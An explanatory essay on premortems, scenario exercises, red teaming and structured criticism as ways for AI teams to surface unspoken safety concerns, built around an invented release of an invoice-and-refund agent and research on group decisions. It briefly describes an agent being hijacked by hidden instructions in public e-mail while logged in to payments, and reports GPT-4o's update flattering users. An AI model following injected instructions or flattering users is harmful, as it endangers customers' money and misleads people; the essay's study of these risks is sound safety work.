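# Premortems, scenario exercises and unspoken safety concerns in AI teams

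## What goes unsaid in a team, and how the exercises work

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it more than thirty years ago, and companies, government agencies and research organisations have since adopted it. Premortems, scenario exercises and tabletop exercises are all future-framed exercises, meaning group exercises that start from an imagined future. Teams often go ahead with plans that some members privately doubt, or that nobody would approve if everyone shared what they knew. Asking people to explain a failure is meant to get them to mention things they would leave out when discussing a plan they are supposed to support.

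### Six people and a release

Suppose six people at an AI company meet to approve the release of an agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. This one handles invoices and refunds for businesses. The product lead chairs the meeting, and the other five come from evaluation, infrastructure, sales, security and customer support. The agent has passed its safety tests, and the launch date is already public. The product lead asks whether anyone has concerns. Nobody answers, and the release goes ahead.

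The evaluation engineer suspected that some of the test tasks had leaked into the training data, because the agent's safety scores had jumped within a fortnight. But the engineer had no proof, and checking would have meant missing the deadline, so the engineer said nothing. This is a withheld concern, a doubt that a team member already has but chooses not to voice.

The infrastructure engineer knew that the live agent would stay logged in to each customer's payment system between tasks, whereas in the tests a script wiped everything after every task. The salesperson knew that the first large customer planned to let the agent read e-mail from the general public. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that a stranger could e-mail the agent hidden instructions, which it might follow while logged in to the payment system. Neither colleague mentioned what they knew, because each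 assumed that the others already knew it or that it didn't matter. This is unshared information. Psychologists call a decision like this a hidden profile, because the team can see the best option (here, to delay) only when its members pool what they separately know.

There was also a danger no one had thought of. Some months later, two customers who traded with each other were both using the agent. Both copies had been told to settle disputes amicably, and they sent the same refund back and forth several hundred times. To find this risk in advance, someone would have had to imagine it or see it happen in a test.

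An actual release can involve something close to all three at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had made the model flatter users and endorse their anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Several changes to the training had each looked beneficial alone but, on the company's early assessment, may have tipped the model into flattery when combined. The company had also not fully recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

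This case only loosely matches the invented one, though. The testers did tell the company about their unease, and it launched anyway because the test results and trial users' ratings were good. There is also no sign in the account that different people knew about different parts of the combined problem. They may all have known about every change and still not foreseen the joint effect. A premortem might have helped the testers name their unease, since nobody in the hands-on testing had specifically flagged flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The company would still have had to decide how much weight to give that unease against the favourable numbers.

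### Why one method may not reach all of it

The evaluation engineer knows what to say and needs only a reason to think that saying it is safe or welcome. Sometimes a pointed question from the person in charge is enough. McDermott (2023), writing for the American research organisation MITRE, describes a class on premortems that Klein taught at a conference in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody had any. When Klein then asked whether anyone had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up, including McDermott's. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but assumed that Klein had a reason for them. Klein concluded that people don't speak up when they have the chance, and that this is why teams need a premortem. The episode supports the first conclusion, but its support for the second is less clear, because people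 raised their hands before anyone had imagined a failure.

The infrastructure engineer was not holding back a concern, so permission to speak would not have helped. Neither would an anonymous suggestion box, though it might have helped the evaluation engineer. Unshared information comes out when people have an occasion to state facts that seem too ordinary to mention, and it becomes useful only if somebody notices that two of those facts are connected. Hidden-profile experiments give each member of a group different facts about the same choice to test whether the group can do this.

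Candour and pooling are not enough for the refund loop. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment (2020)* takes its title from a distinction the writer Arthur C. Clarke drew in 1962 between two ways forecasters go wrong. They may be unable to conceive of new possibilities, which he called a failure of nerve, or their picture of the future may leave out much of its complexity, which he called a failure of imagination. The paper treats the second as more pressing in AI, where research quickly becomes products that reach a great many people.

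Some of this risk is measurable without anyone imagining anything. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, start from a problem familiar to ecologists: after recording many animals, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a species not yet on the list? The classic answer, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is to take the number of species recorded exactly once and divide it by the total number of animals. If 2,000 test runs of an agent have turned up ten kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 10/2,000, or half a per cent. A developer who looks at such a figure after every run and stops when it seems low enough will tend to stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that stays valid however often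 the developer looks. The developer picks a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and the procedure ends testing at a time T such that

P(R_T < ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where R_T is the probability, at that moment, that the next run will produce a failure unlike any so far. The bound gives the developer a reason to stop testing or to continue. It doesn't name the failures that remain, and it applies to the mix of tasks for which the developer has set it up. If every test of the refund agent involves a single copy working alone, the loop between two copies will never enter the calculation.

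### What a count of risks leaves out

People who run premortems usually judge them by the number of risks they list. The largest published tally comes from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (May 2017) covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, in which teams identified 1,232 risks. Sessions took about three hours and produced an average of 32 risks each, with a range of 11 to 60. On the projects that later compiled a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74 per cent) came from the premortem, and the rest came from later activity-by-activity reviews. Those reviews found major, moderate and low risks in roughly the same proportions as the premortems.

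These are respectable figures for an afternoon's work, but they don't show what kinds of risk the teams raised. A listed risk may be one that a member had kept back for weeks, or equally one that everybody knew and would have mentioned if the manager had simply asked for a list. The 26 per cent is also hard to interpret. EFCOG suggests that the teams knew more by the time of the later reviews, or that those reviews used more detailed prompts, and the figure is consistent with either explanation. The teams also did the premortem first, when the obvious risks had yet to be listed.

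Even in a well-described case, it can be hard to tell whether a premortem brought out a concern someone had been withholding or prompted a new one. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a team preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would run poorly on some of the laptops used in the field, taking hours to give an answer. It turned out that the developers had already built a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. They had plainly withheld the shortcut, but Klein doesn't say whether the team member had known about the laptop problem since the kickoff or first thought of it during the exercise. To find out, someone would have had to ask each member privately, before the exercise, what they knew and what worried them.

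The release team could produce a long list with "logins persist between tasks" as item nine and "customer will connect a public inbox" as item twenty-three. Both would add to the count even if none of the six people noticed the connection between them.

### The premortem, step by step

Klein's 2007 article gives the standard form of the premortem. An earlier version appeared in his book *The Power of Intuition* (2003), which the US National Weather Service condensed for its staff in *The Pre-Mortem*. Practitioners agree on the order of the steps but differ a good deal on the details.

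1. Someone briefs the team on the plan, so that everyone is criticising the same thing. At Savannah River a senior member of the project does this, and the briefing runs on into the first period of operation, so that problems which would appear only after completion come into view. EFCOG also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and holding the session early, while a listed risk is less likely to sound like criticism of a colleague's work.

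2. The leader announces that the plan has failed. This is a statement of fact within the exercise, and the team doesn't debate how likely it is. In the Weather Service version the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer talk to each other, but the ball is too cheap to show the cause. The product lead in the release example might say: it is six months from now, we have withdrawn the agent, and our largest customer is suing us.

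3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone and in silence. Klein wants people to include the things they would ordinarily leave out as impolitic. The Weather Service allows three minutes and McDermott two, while at Savannah River the silence can last twenty, and the facilitator moves on once fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. EFCOG's reason for the ban on talking is that in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people set the direction and the rest follow.

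4. The members read out their reasons one at a time, going around the table, while someone records them where all can see. Klein has the project manager start. Nobody reads a whole list at once, because the first speaker might use up everyone else's points. The rounds continue until the lists are empty, though some leaders stop sooner.

5. The team turns to remedies. In Klein's article this falls to the project manager, who goes through the list after the session and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. At Savannah River the whole team writes a response under each risk, and members can mark the three that worry them most with sticky notes. The Weather Service has the team deal with the two or three gravest items first and hold another meeting for the rest.

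6. Somebody keeps the list and brings it back. The Weather Service suggests every three to four months, so that the team stays alert to problems that may be emerging.

The differences matter when people compare results. A half-hour session with two minutes of writing and a half-day session that feeds a formal risk register are both called premortems, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally productive.

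### Several ingredients in one exercise

A team that follows these steps departs from an ordinary meeting in at least four ways. It treats failure as certain, its members write before they talk, they speak in turn, and the person in charge has openly asked for criticism. Any one of these differences could explain the concerns that members raise.

Silent writing, speaking in turn and assuming failure can each be used without the others. Silent writing has its own literature, under the name brainwriting, and health researchers have deliberately combined it with the assumed failure. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes a "brainwriting premortem" in which clinic staff examined a new procedure for helping patients stop smoking. Any chair can ask each person to speak in turn without mentioning failure, and one person can imagine a failure alone.

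The leader's part in a premortem is easy to overlook because it is seldom listed as a step. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a premortem at a technology company that was about to build an analytics system for an aviation program. With the sponsor's support, the project leader announced that the project had flopped, gave the team two minutes to write down reasons, and then read one out first to show that the meeting was meant for honest disclosure. After three rounds, the main problems on the whiteboard were organisational, such as getting senior sign-off and winning over people who did not want to learn a new system. Imagining the failure may well have helped people speak up, but the team might have said the same things to any boss who began by admitting a weakness in the plan.

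The parts of the exercise plausibly help with different kinds of silence. The evaluation engineer would gain most from the leader's example, and perhaps from the pretence that the failure has already happened, which turns an objection into an answer to a question. Taking turns gives the infrastructure engineer and the salesperson a chance to speak, if they think to write their facts down as causes of failure. Treating the failure as certain might make someone search harder and find the refund loop. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to keep the silent writing, the turns and the leader the same and change only the question, from "what might go wrong?" to "what went wrong?". Few researchers have done this. *The premortem*, an online textbook chapter, calls the academic literature on the technique thin.

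### The neighbouring exercises

A scenario exercise starts from several imagined futures, which need not be bad. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, defines scenarios as stories about a range of possible futures that help people understand what living in them would be like. Unlike forecasters, who project past trends forward and assume the system will keep working the same way, scenario writers allow the system itself to change. Planners can then stress-test a policy by checking how it holds up in each scenario, or "backcast" by working out the steps that lead to a future they want. Some exercises also assign roles. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on governing AI systems that gave participants a story with set roles, constraints and objectives. The organisers found that detailed assumptions reduced unproductive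 "what if" debates and led to more specific proposals, though they offer this as practical advice, not as a systematic evaluation. Ruling out some "what if" questions may also exclude a risk that nobody has thought of.

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through how they would respond to a simulated emergency, whereas a premortem team works backwards from a failure to its causes. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the scenario in a basic tabletop stays fixed while players work through a list of problems, but in an advanced one, new messages change the situation and the story continues from the players' decisions. If the release team played out a Monday on which a customer reports missing money, it might discover that none of its six members has the authority to switch the agent off.

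Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to find flaws in a system, plan or organisation by acting as its opponent. In AI the term usually has a narrower sense. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that this loses most of the original idea. They trace the practice from a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through American simulations of the Soviet Union to the units that the US Department of Defense set up after the attacks of September 2001 to challenge its own assumptions. They argue that red teamers should question a project from its conception, including whether it needs AI at all, and they recommend a premortem before anyone starts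 developing a model. According to the Weather Service's summary of Klein, red teams consist of outsiders and cost too much to meet often, while a team can run a premortem on itself.

A retrospective review is a structured look back at what happened. In the software industry it is usually a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up work to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI's account of the flattering update is a public example. Unlike a premortem team, reviewers have real events to explain, but only after the damage has occurred.

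### Three explanations

People who use or study these exercises disagree about why the exercises work when they do. Klein and other advocates of the premortem think that imagining that failure is certain frees people to voice doubts and helps them find reasons they would otherwise miss. Another view is that any structured criticism works about as well, so sincerely asking people to list a plan's weaknesses, and giving them time to answer, would bring out much the same things. Researchers who study psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished or held against the speaker, focus on the risks of speaking up. They think an hour's exercise will change little unless the people with power make it safe to speak candidly both before and after it.

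## The view that imagining failure frees people to speak

In most planning meetings, people look clever when they improve the plan and difficult when they find fault with it. Klein thinks a leader can reverse this. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein calls the premortem a "sneaky way" to get people to think against a plan without meeting resistance, because they now show how clever they are by explaining why it failed. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

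1. Some members of a team already have doubts about its plan.
2. They say nothing, because voicing a doubt looks disloyal.
3. Once the leader has declared that the plan failed, finding a cause looks competent.
4. The doubts therefore come out.

The show of hands in Klein's class, moments after nobody had offered a comment, illustrates the first premise. Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for work on decisions under uncertainty, makes the fullest case for the second. In Financial Advisor's *Bias, Blindness and How We Truly Think*, an extract from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he describes a team nearing a decision. Members gradually stop airing doubts, and eventually their colleagues treat doubt as evidence of flawed loyalty. With only supporters speaking, the group becomes overconfident. Kahneman says the premortem's main virtue is that it "legitimizes doubts".

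Asking the team for a risk analysis may not free people to speak as a premortem does. According to the Weather Service's summary of Klein's book, such reviews often carry a subtle message that nobody should find a problem big enough to stop the project, since neither the leader nor the people who wrote the plan want to hear of one.

Some first-hand testimony supports the third premise. Long before the 2022 class, McDermott was a new graduate at a kickoff meeting where Klein, who owned the company, announced that the project had failed and asked everyone why. McDermott felt pressure to say something insightful, to show that a newcomer belonged there, and remembers being excited to offer an idea nobody else had considered. McKinsey's *Premortems*, which describes the aviation project, reports that team members compete to raise the most worrying problem and that colleagues admire the winners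 for their foresight.

This testimony supports the third premise better than it supports the conclusion. Klein tells McKinsey that people in such a contest want to find a problem nobody else has thought of. That rewards inventing a problem much more than raising a worry half the room already shares, and a junior employee searching for something clever to say is not voicing an old doubt. McDermott also advises leaders to accept only new answers as they go round the table, which saves time but loses useful evidence. If four of the six people in the release meeting had separately written "the safety scores rose too fast", the whiteboard would show it once. Four matching notes about something nobody had mentioned would strongly suggest that the team had been holding it back, and the leader could preserve that evidence by collecting the sheets.

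A premortem might draw out doubts even when no one wants to look clever. In Farnam Street's *Daniel Kahneman*, the notes to a podcast interview, Kahneman observes that anyone who slows a team down near a decision becomes the enemy. A premortem requires everyone to find fault, so the person who does it no longer stands out. This would help the evaluation engineer more than a prize for originality would.

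Klein also argues that people who ask how a plan might go wrong still assume, without noticing, that it will basically work, which narrows their search. Assuming that the plan has failed removes this restriction, so even sincere supporters may find new threats. Klein cites a 1989 study of prospective hindsight (explaining a future event as if it had already happened) and credits it with a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons for outcomes. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show that people become more willing to say those reasons aloud.

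### What Klein's cases can show

The story of the field laptops fits the argument well. The quiet team member argued that the project was impractical unless someone found a way round the problem, so a premortem can bring out a concern serious enough to make a project unworkable after a long meeting has failed to do so. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Klein chose the example and gives no count of the sessions that turned up nothing. The premortem was also the team's second look at the plan, and someone who had thought about laptops since the first meeting might have mentioned them at any second meeting.

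In Klein's account, the shortcut the developers had kept quiet about came to light after a colleague described the exact problem it solved. To speak up, they may have needed a specific problem to respond to more than an imagined disaster.

Another of Klein's examples is better evidence for the second premise, though he gives it only a sentence. At a Fortune 50-size company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest in it waned when the chief executive retired. People have obvious reasons not to volunteer in an ordinary meeting that a project of that size depends on one person's enthusiasm. Pretending to look back on the failure let the executive say so without predicting anything about the boss.

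In a third session, a senior executive blamed the imagined failure of a research project on a lack of time to prepare a business case before the company reviewed its new products. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during a 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly revised the plan. The session was useful, but a senior executive has less to fear from speaking up than most people in the room. The executive may have known the review calendar when the others did not. If so, the premortem brought out unshared information rather than freeing the executive to speak.

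### Eight years at Savannah River

Unlike anecdotes, the record of the 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site includes the poor sessions as well as the good ones. Managers there tried the method shortly after Klein's article appeared in September 2007. Participants in the pilot identified 46 risks in about two hours, and the site then made premortems a standard early step in its projects. After almost eight years of use, EFCOG concluded that the technique draws out risks "far more efficiently" than other techniques.

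EFCOG says the other exercises produce a fraction of what a premortem does, but it gives no figures for them. Its only timings are for premortems, and no team at the site spent the same three hours on a different exercise for comparison.

Running the premortem first also inflated its share of the registered risks, 313 out of 425. If the teams had started with the activity-by-activity review, that review would presumably have produced the larger share. A fairer trial would have varied the order from project to project, or used one method on half the projects and the other method on the rest.

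The risk grades are more informative. EFCOG looked at 19 projects that had got far enough to grade their risks, and counted as major any risk graded "high" or classed as force majeure, meaning an event outside anyone's control. Major risks made up 19 per cent of the risks from the premortems and the same share of those that later reviews added. Applying that share to the totals gives about 59 major risks from the premortems and 21 that the premortems missed. EFCOG expects an early premortem to capture most of the significant risks, and on these figures the premortems captured roughly three-quarters of them, the same proportion as for risks in general.

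If premortems were especially good at bringing out what people dare not say, one might expect the gravest risks to be over-represented in them, because a grave risk is usually the hardest to raise against a popular plan. The grades show no sign of that, but they are weak evidence either way, since a minor risk can embarrass a colleague far more than a grave one such as a hurricane. The data are also in some doubt, because the two charts give identical percentages in all four grades (6, 13, 41 and 40), and EFCOG may have printed the same chart twice.

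The projects also went on to use fewer risks than people wrote on the whiteboard. Project premortems listed 34 risks on average, so 19 of them would have listed about 650. If the 425 registered risks came from those same 19 projects, about a third of the risks people wrote down never reached a register as separate items. Some of these were probably duplicates or trivial, and some may have been the awkward remarks Klein hopes to hear, but the record doesn't show which.

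Advocates can reply that a project manager doesn't need to know any of this. Teams at Savannah River identified and recorded a risk every three and a half minutes, or every five and a half including time to work out a response. EFCOG insists that the premortem must not be a project's only risk assessment, and values it because the later review starts with about 75 per cent of the work done. Early discovery matters too. If the infrastructure engineer mentions the persistent logins while the team is designing the refund agent, somebody can change the design in a few days. If the engineer first mentions them at the release meeting, the company misses its public launch date.

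That is a good reason to hold a premortem, but it would apply even if nobody in the room had been withholding anything, so it lends little support to the claim that imagining failure frees people to speak. Much of the speed probably comes from having a dozen specialists write at the same time, which they could do in answer to almost any question.

### When to hold one

Advocates disagree about when to hold a premortem, which matters for how the method is supposed to work. EFCOG recommends holding it early, when criticism is less likely to offend. Kahneman recommends holding it when the organisation is close to an important decision but has not yet committed to it, because by then, he says, doubt has come to look like disloyalty.

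Both pieces of advice are sensible, but an early premortem takes place when people are not yet holding back much, so its results will mainly reflect how well they search for problems. A premortem just before a decision is the real test of whether imagining failure can overcome pressure to agree. The Savannah River sessions were nearly all early ones, so even a much better record from that site would be little evidence of how well a premortem would work in the release meeting, where the launch date is public and the evaluation engineer is keeping quiet.

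### What Kahneman's support is worth

Kahneman's endorsement is persuasive partly because he and Klein came from opposing schools. Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions often serve them well, while Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition misleads people. In the McKinsey interview, they still disagree about checklists and how far to trust an executive's gut feeling, but they agree about the premortem. Others came to it through practice, including Miller and Rosenblum, who report using it successfully in reviews of American defence plans.

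Kahneman's case for the premortem is modest. He tells McKinsey that the exercise is very easy to do and well worth the effort, and in his book he says that it is no panacea. He guesses that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted won't generally make anyone abandon it, though people will probably adjust it in ways that everybody recognises as improvements. Lux Capital's *Risk, Bias and Decision Making* (2022), the notes to a recorded lunch at which he discussed the method with other decision specialists, mentions recent research in which premortems did not always help people and groups change their minds.

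He also says in the interview that executives find his ideas interesting but hardly ever want to apply them, "except for the premortem", which people love. He says leaders resist the rest because any procedure will cause others to question their judgement, and they don't want that. Leaders may make an exception for the premortem because it works so well or, if plans nearly always survive it with a few adjustments, because it seldom threatens a decision they have already made. This hardly matters for a refund agent that needs a small fix. But if the release should be delayed, an exercise that reliably produces small fixes could leave the team more comfortable with a bad decision.

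### "They did it wrongly"

Klein accepts that premortems sometimes disappoint. With Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who became finance professors, he wrote a paper whose title refers to "the misuse of premortems on Wall Street" and to a powerful tool made flaccid. Gandhi (2021), a research poster on premortems and overconfidence, lists it as an unpublished manuscript from 2019. The notes to a podcast interview with all three (Capital Allocators, 2019) describe the paper as a detailed look at how to conduct the exercise properly.

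The complaint could well be right. An investment firm might tell its analysts to end every proposal with a page headed "premortem". An analyst who wants the deal to go through could then fill in the page alone, listing three risks that everyone expects to see. If no leader declares a failure, no colleague writes anything and nobody gets a turn to speak, disappointing results are not evidence against Klein's method.

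If people decide afterwards that a session that found a serious problem was a proper premortem and one that found nothing was misuse, no result could count as evidence against the method. Klein's published steps are specific enough to prevent this. Before anyone knows how the project turned out, an observer can check whether the leader stated the failure as a fact, whether everyone wrote alone, and whether the rounds continued until all the reasons were recorded. Some admired sessions would fail this check, including the one McKinsey describes, in which an aviation team stopped after three rounds.

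The defence also implies that premortems are harder to run well than is often claimed. Kahneman recommends the premortem for its ease, EFCOG calls it "extremely simple", and McDermott writes that a team can do it in under half an hour. If professional investors, who lose money when they misjudge a risk, commonly get it wrong, a company adopting it should expect to make similar mistakes. Klein has a commercial interest in saying that premortems take skill, since his firm sells a course on running them, ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell the training.

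Premortems run by trained leaders who follow every step may well get people to voice concerns they would otherwise keep to themselves. Whether busy teams get the same benefit from a page of instructions is a separate question. Both claims need testing, but the misuse defence applies only to the first, because botched sessions count as evidence about the second. In either case, Klein's view makes a testable prediction. In otherwise identical sessions, members should raise doubts they had confided beforehand more often when the leader declares the plan a failure than when the leader sincerely asks what is wrong with it.

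## The view that any structured criticism works as well

The rival view holds that a premortem works almost entirely because people are sincerely asked for criticism, write silently and take turns speaking, and that announcing that the plan has failed adds little. On this view, the evaluation engineer would have mentioned the suspicious test scores just as readily if the product lead had said, "I'm sure this release has weaknesses I can't see. Take five minutes, write down the worst ones you know about, and then we'll go round the table."

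Someone who holds this view can accept every success that Klein and EFCOG report. Imagining failure was always combined with other practices, so the successes could be due to it or to structured criticism in general. Managers also had groups criticise plans, without imagining a future, well before the premortem existed.

### Four older methods

In devil's advocacy, the leader assigns someone to argue against the favoured plan, regardless of what that person believes. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 to 1983 had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. The product lead might give the job to the security specialist, who would attack the case for launching while the others defended it or changed the plan.

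Dialectical inquiry adds a second plan. One side presents the recommended plan and its assumptions, the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two argue until the decision-makers can see which assumptions hold up. The case for launching the refund agent assumes that the tests resemble real use. An opposing side would assume that they don't, and might propose a trial with three customers. To defend the original plan, someone would have to say how the tests differ from live operation, and might then mention the persistent logins.

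The nominal group technique dates from around 1970. A leader poses a question, and the members write their answers in silence, then read them out one at a time while someone records them. The group discusses each item, mainly to make sure everyone understands it, and then the members rank the items privately. A leader who asked "why did this release fail?" before the release would be running something very close to a premortem.

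Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with questionnaires. A coordinator sends experts a questionnaire, summarises their answers and reasons without names, and returns the summary so they can reconsider, usually for two or more rounds. The evaluation engineer could report the suspected leak without the product lead learning who had raised it. But Delphi can take weeks, and the experts see only what the coordinator puts in the summary.

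| Method | Who criticises | Do members write alone first? | How they exchange views | Is failure assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | One assigned member | Not usually | Open debate | No |
| Dialectical inquiry | Supporters of two opposed plans | Each side prepares a case | Open debate | No |
| Nominal group technique | Everyone, if the question asks for criticism | Yes | In turn | No |
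| Delphi | Everyone, if the question asks for criticism | Yes | In writing, without names | No |
| Premortem | Everyone | Yes | In turn | Yes |

### Writing alone

The best evidence for the rival view concerns independent writing. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups talking together with the same number of people working separately. In the earliest, from 1958, people brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The combined lists of four people who had worked alone contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups produced. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the 22 experiments, and the other four, all with groups of two, were ties. Results for the quality of ideas were mixed.

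Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups do worse. People produced more when they expected someone to assess their individual output, but groups still did worse. Fear of evaluation also reduced output, though the researchers could not show that it explained the gap. Most of the loss came from having to wait while other people talked. Other psychologists have since put more weight on social discomfort. Silent writing is a sensible remedy under either explanation, and it works without asking people to imagine a disaster.

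Taking turns seems to help too. In a 1972 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe, groups produced more ideas when members had to speak in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing to add. In the release meeting, the evaluation engineer could stay silent without anyone noticing. It would be harder to say "pass" aloud while withholding a suspicion about the test data.

In a premortem, group discussion follows the writing, and there is also evidence for that order. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared teams that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone. The groups that started alone produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time, and both their average idea and their best idea were better. They were also better at picking out their best ideas, but both kinds of group were poor at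 this in absolute terms. A team that lists thirty risks and then votes on which three to deal with may therefore pick the wrong three.

These experiments explain why a group produces a long list of risks better than they explain why someone speaks up when it takes courage. The participants were thinking up products or ways to improve community relations, and no boss's launch date depended on their answers. The evaluation engineer already had the idea and plenty of time to say it, so waiting for a turn to speak was not the problem.

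People can also learn to criticise their own beliefs without picturing the future. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. The thinking strategy that researchers taught most often was to come up with arguments against one's initial belief. In one experiment, this corrected managers' tendency to let an initial figure sway their ratings of employees. But only two of the 100 experiments dealt with group decisions, so most of this evidence concerns people who did not risk offending colleagues.

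*The premortem* reports evidence against this view. Students who imagined that a pandemic plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its drawbacks. Something in the premortem's instructions evidently mattered in that study, though people can lose confidence in a plan without telling its author.

### Arguing by assignment

Researchers have compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry for half a century. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both improved group performance over approaches in which an expert recommends a plan and nobody is asked to oppose it. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies that followed Richard Mason's 1969 paper, the first on dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy did better in the experiments,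 while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry.

The experimental groups were mostly students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers. Fjermestad notes that leadership clearly played a part in the field studies but was missing from the experiments. A company that brings in consultants to argue two strategies in front of its chief executive has already shown that it wants to hear objections, so the benefits credited to dialectical inquiry may come from that willingness.

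The differences between the methods can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, but took longer to reach a plan than groups using dialectical inquiry.

A more serious weakness of these experiments is that the participants usually all had the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that the improvement might therefore have come from individuals making better use of what they already knew, which a person could do alone. But a release team needs its members to learn from one another.

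### When members know different things

To test that, Greitemeyer and colleagues had 28 groups of three Munich students make a series of choices between three options, such as flats to rent or job candidates. The first three were hidden profiles, tasks in which each member's own facts pointed to a poor option. Half the groups talked freely. In the others, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then switched to another, until everyone had argued for all three.

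Groups using assigned advocacy mentioned 44 per cent of the unshared information, compared with 38 per cent for groups in free discussion. The advocacy groups improved with practice, from 37 per cent in the first task to 49 per cent in the fourth, by which point the two kinds of group differed by more than one standard deviation.

It did not lead to better decisions. Across all the groups, only 7 per cent of the hidden profiles were solved correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking at random. In 74 of the 81 cases where the researchers could make a prediction, the group chose whatever most of its members had preferred before they talked. Greitemeyer and colleagues suspect that people gave less credit to facts that went against their first choice. The experiment was small and had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so a modest benefit remains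 possible. But the groups did so badly that even a modest benefit would have left most of them with the wrong answer.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports a more encouraging result from a single devil's advocate. The researchers gave groups a murder mystery in which each member held different clues, and in some groups they asked one member to question assumptions and push the others to think differently. Those groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that this conflict could make the decision harder to carry out, and recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of constructive criticism.

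Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, says the groups with an advocate performed "much more effectively". But Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, call the effect small and note that it came from a subset of 25 groups, too few for firm conclusions. Roberto also told a reader that the experimenters did not observe what the advocates did, so it is hard to say which part of the role helped.

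The two experiments may have produced different results because of their tasks. In a murder mystery, once the group has all the clues, someone can show who the culprit must be. Choosing a flat is a matter of judgement, so a member who prefers the wrong one can hear every fact and still discount those that count against it. A release decision involves both kinds of task. The security specialist can demonstrate in an afternoon that a stranger's e-mail can hijack a logged-in agent, but testing can't settle whether the company should delay the launch.

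Coffeng and colleagues ran a similar test with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Some groups assigned an advocate to each job candidate or filled in a table of pros and cons, while others only talked. Among the groups that reached a decision, three of the 21 that used a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that only talked. The researchers assigned procedures by meeting, not by group, and the numbers are too small to show that the procedures did harm. Still, people who used a procedure were more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons properly.

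These results count against any claim that structured criticism reliably improves decisions. They don't show that a premortem would have done better, since none of these groups ran one. Even if the methods work equally well, they may all do little to change a group's mind.

### Nemeth's challenge

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks devil's advocacy leaves out the part of dissent that makes other people think. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of the research, describes two experiments. In the first, groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum at first. The messages they read were scripted, and in some groups one member appeared to argue for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's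 advocate.

People who faced a sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides, while those who heard a devil's advocate make the same arguments, word for word, thought of more reasons to support their original view. A company that appoints a devil's advocate to test a launch could therefore end up more committed to launching.

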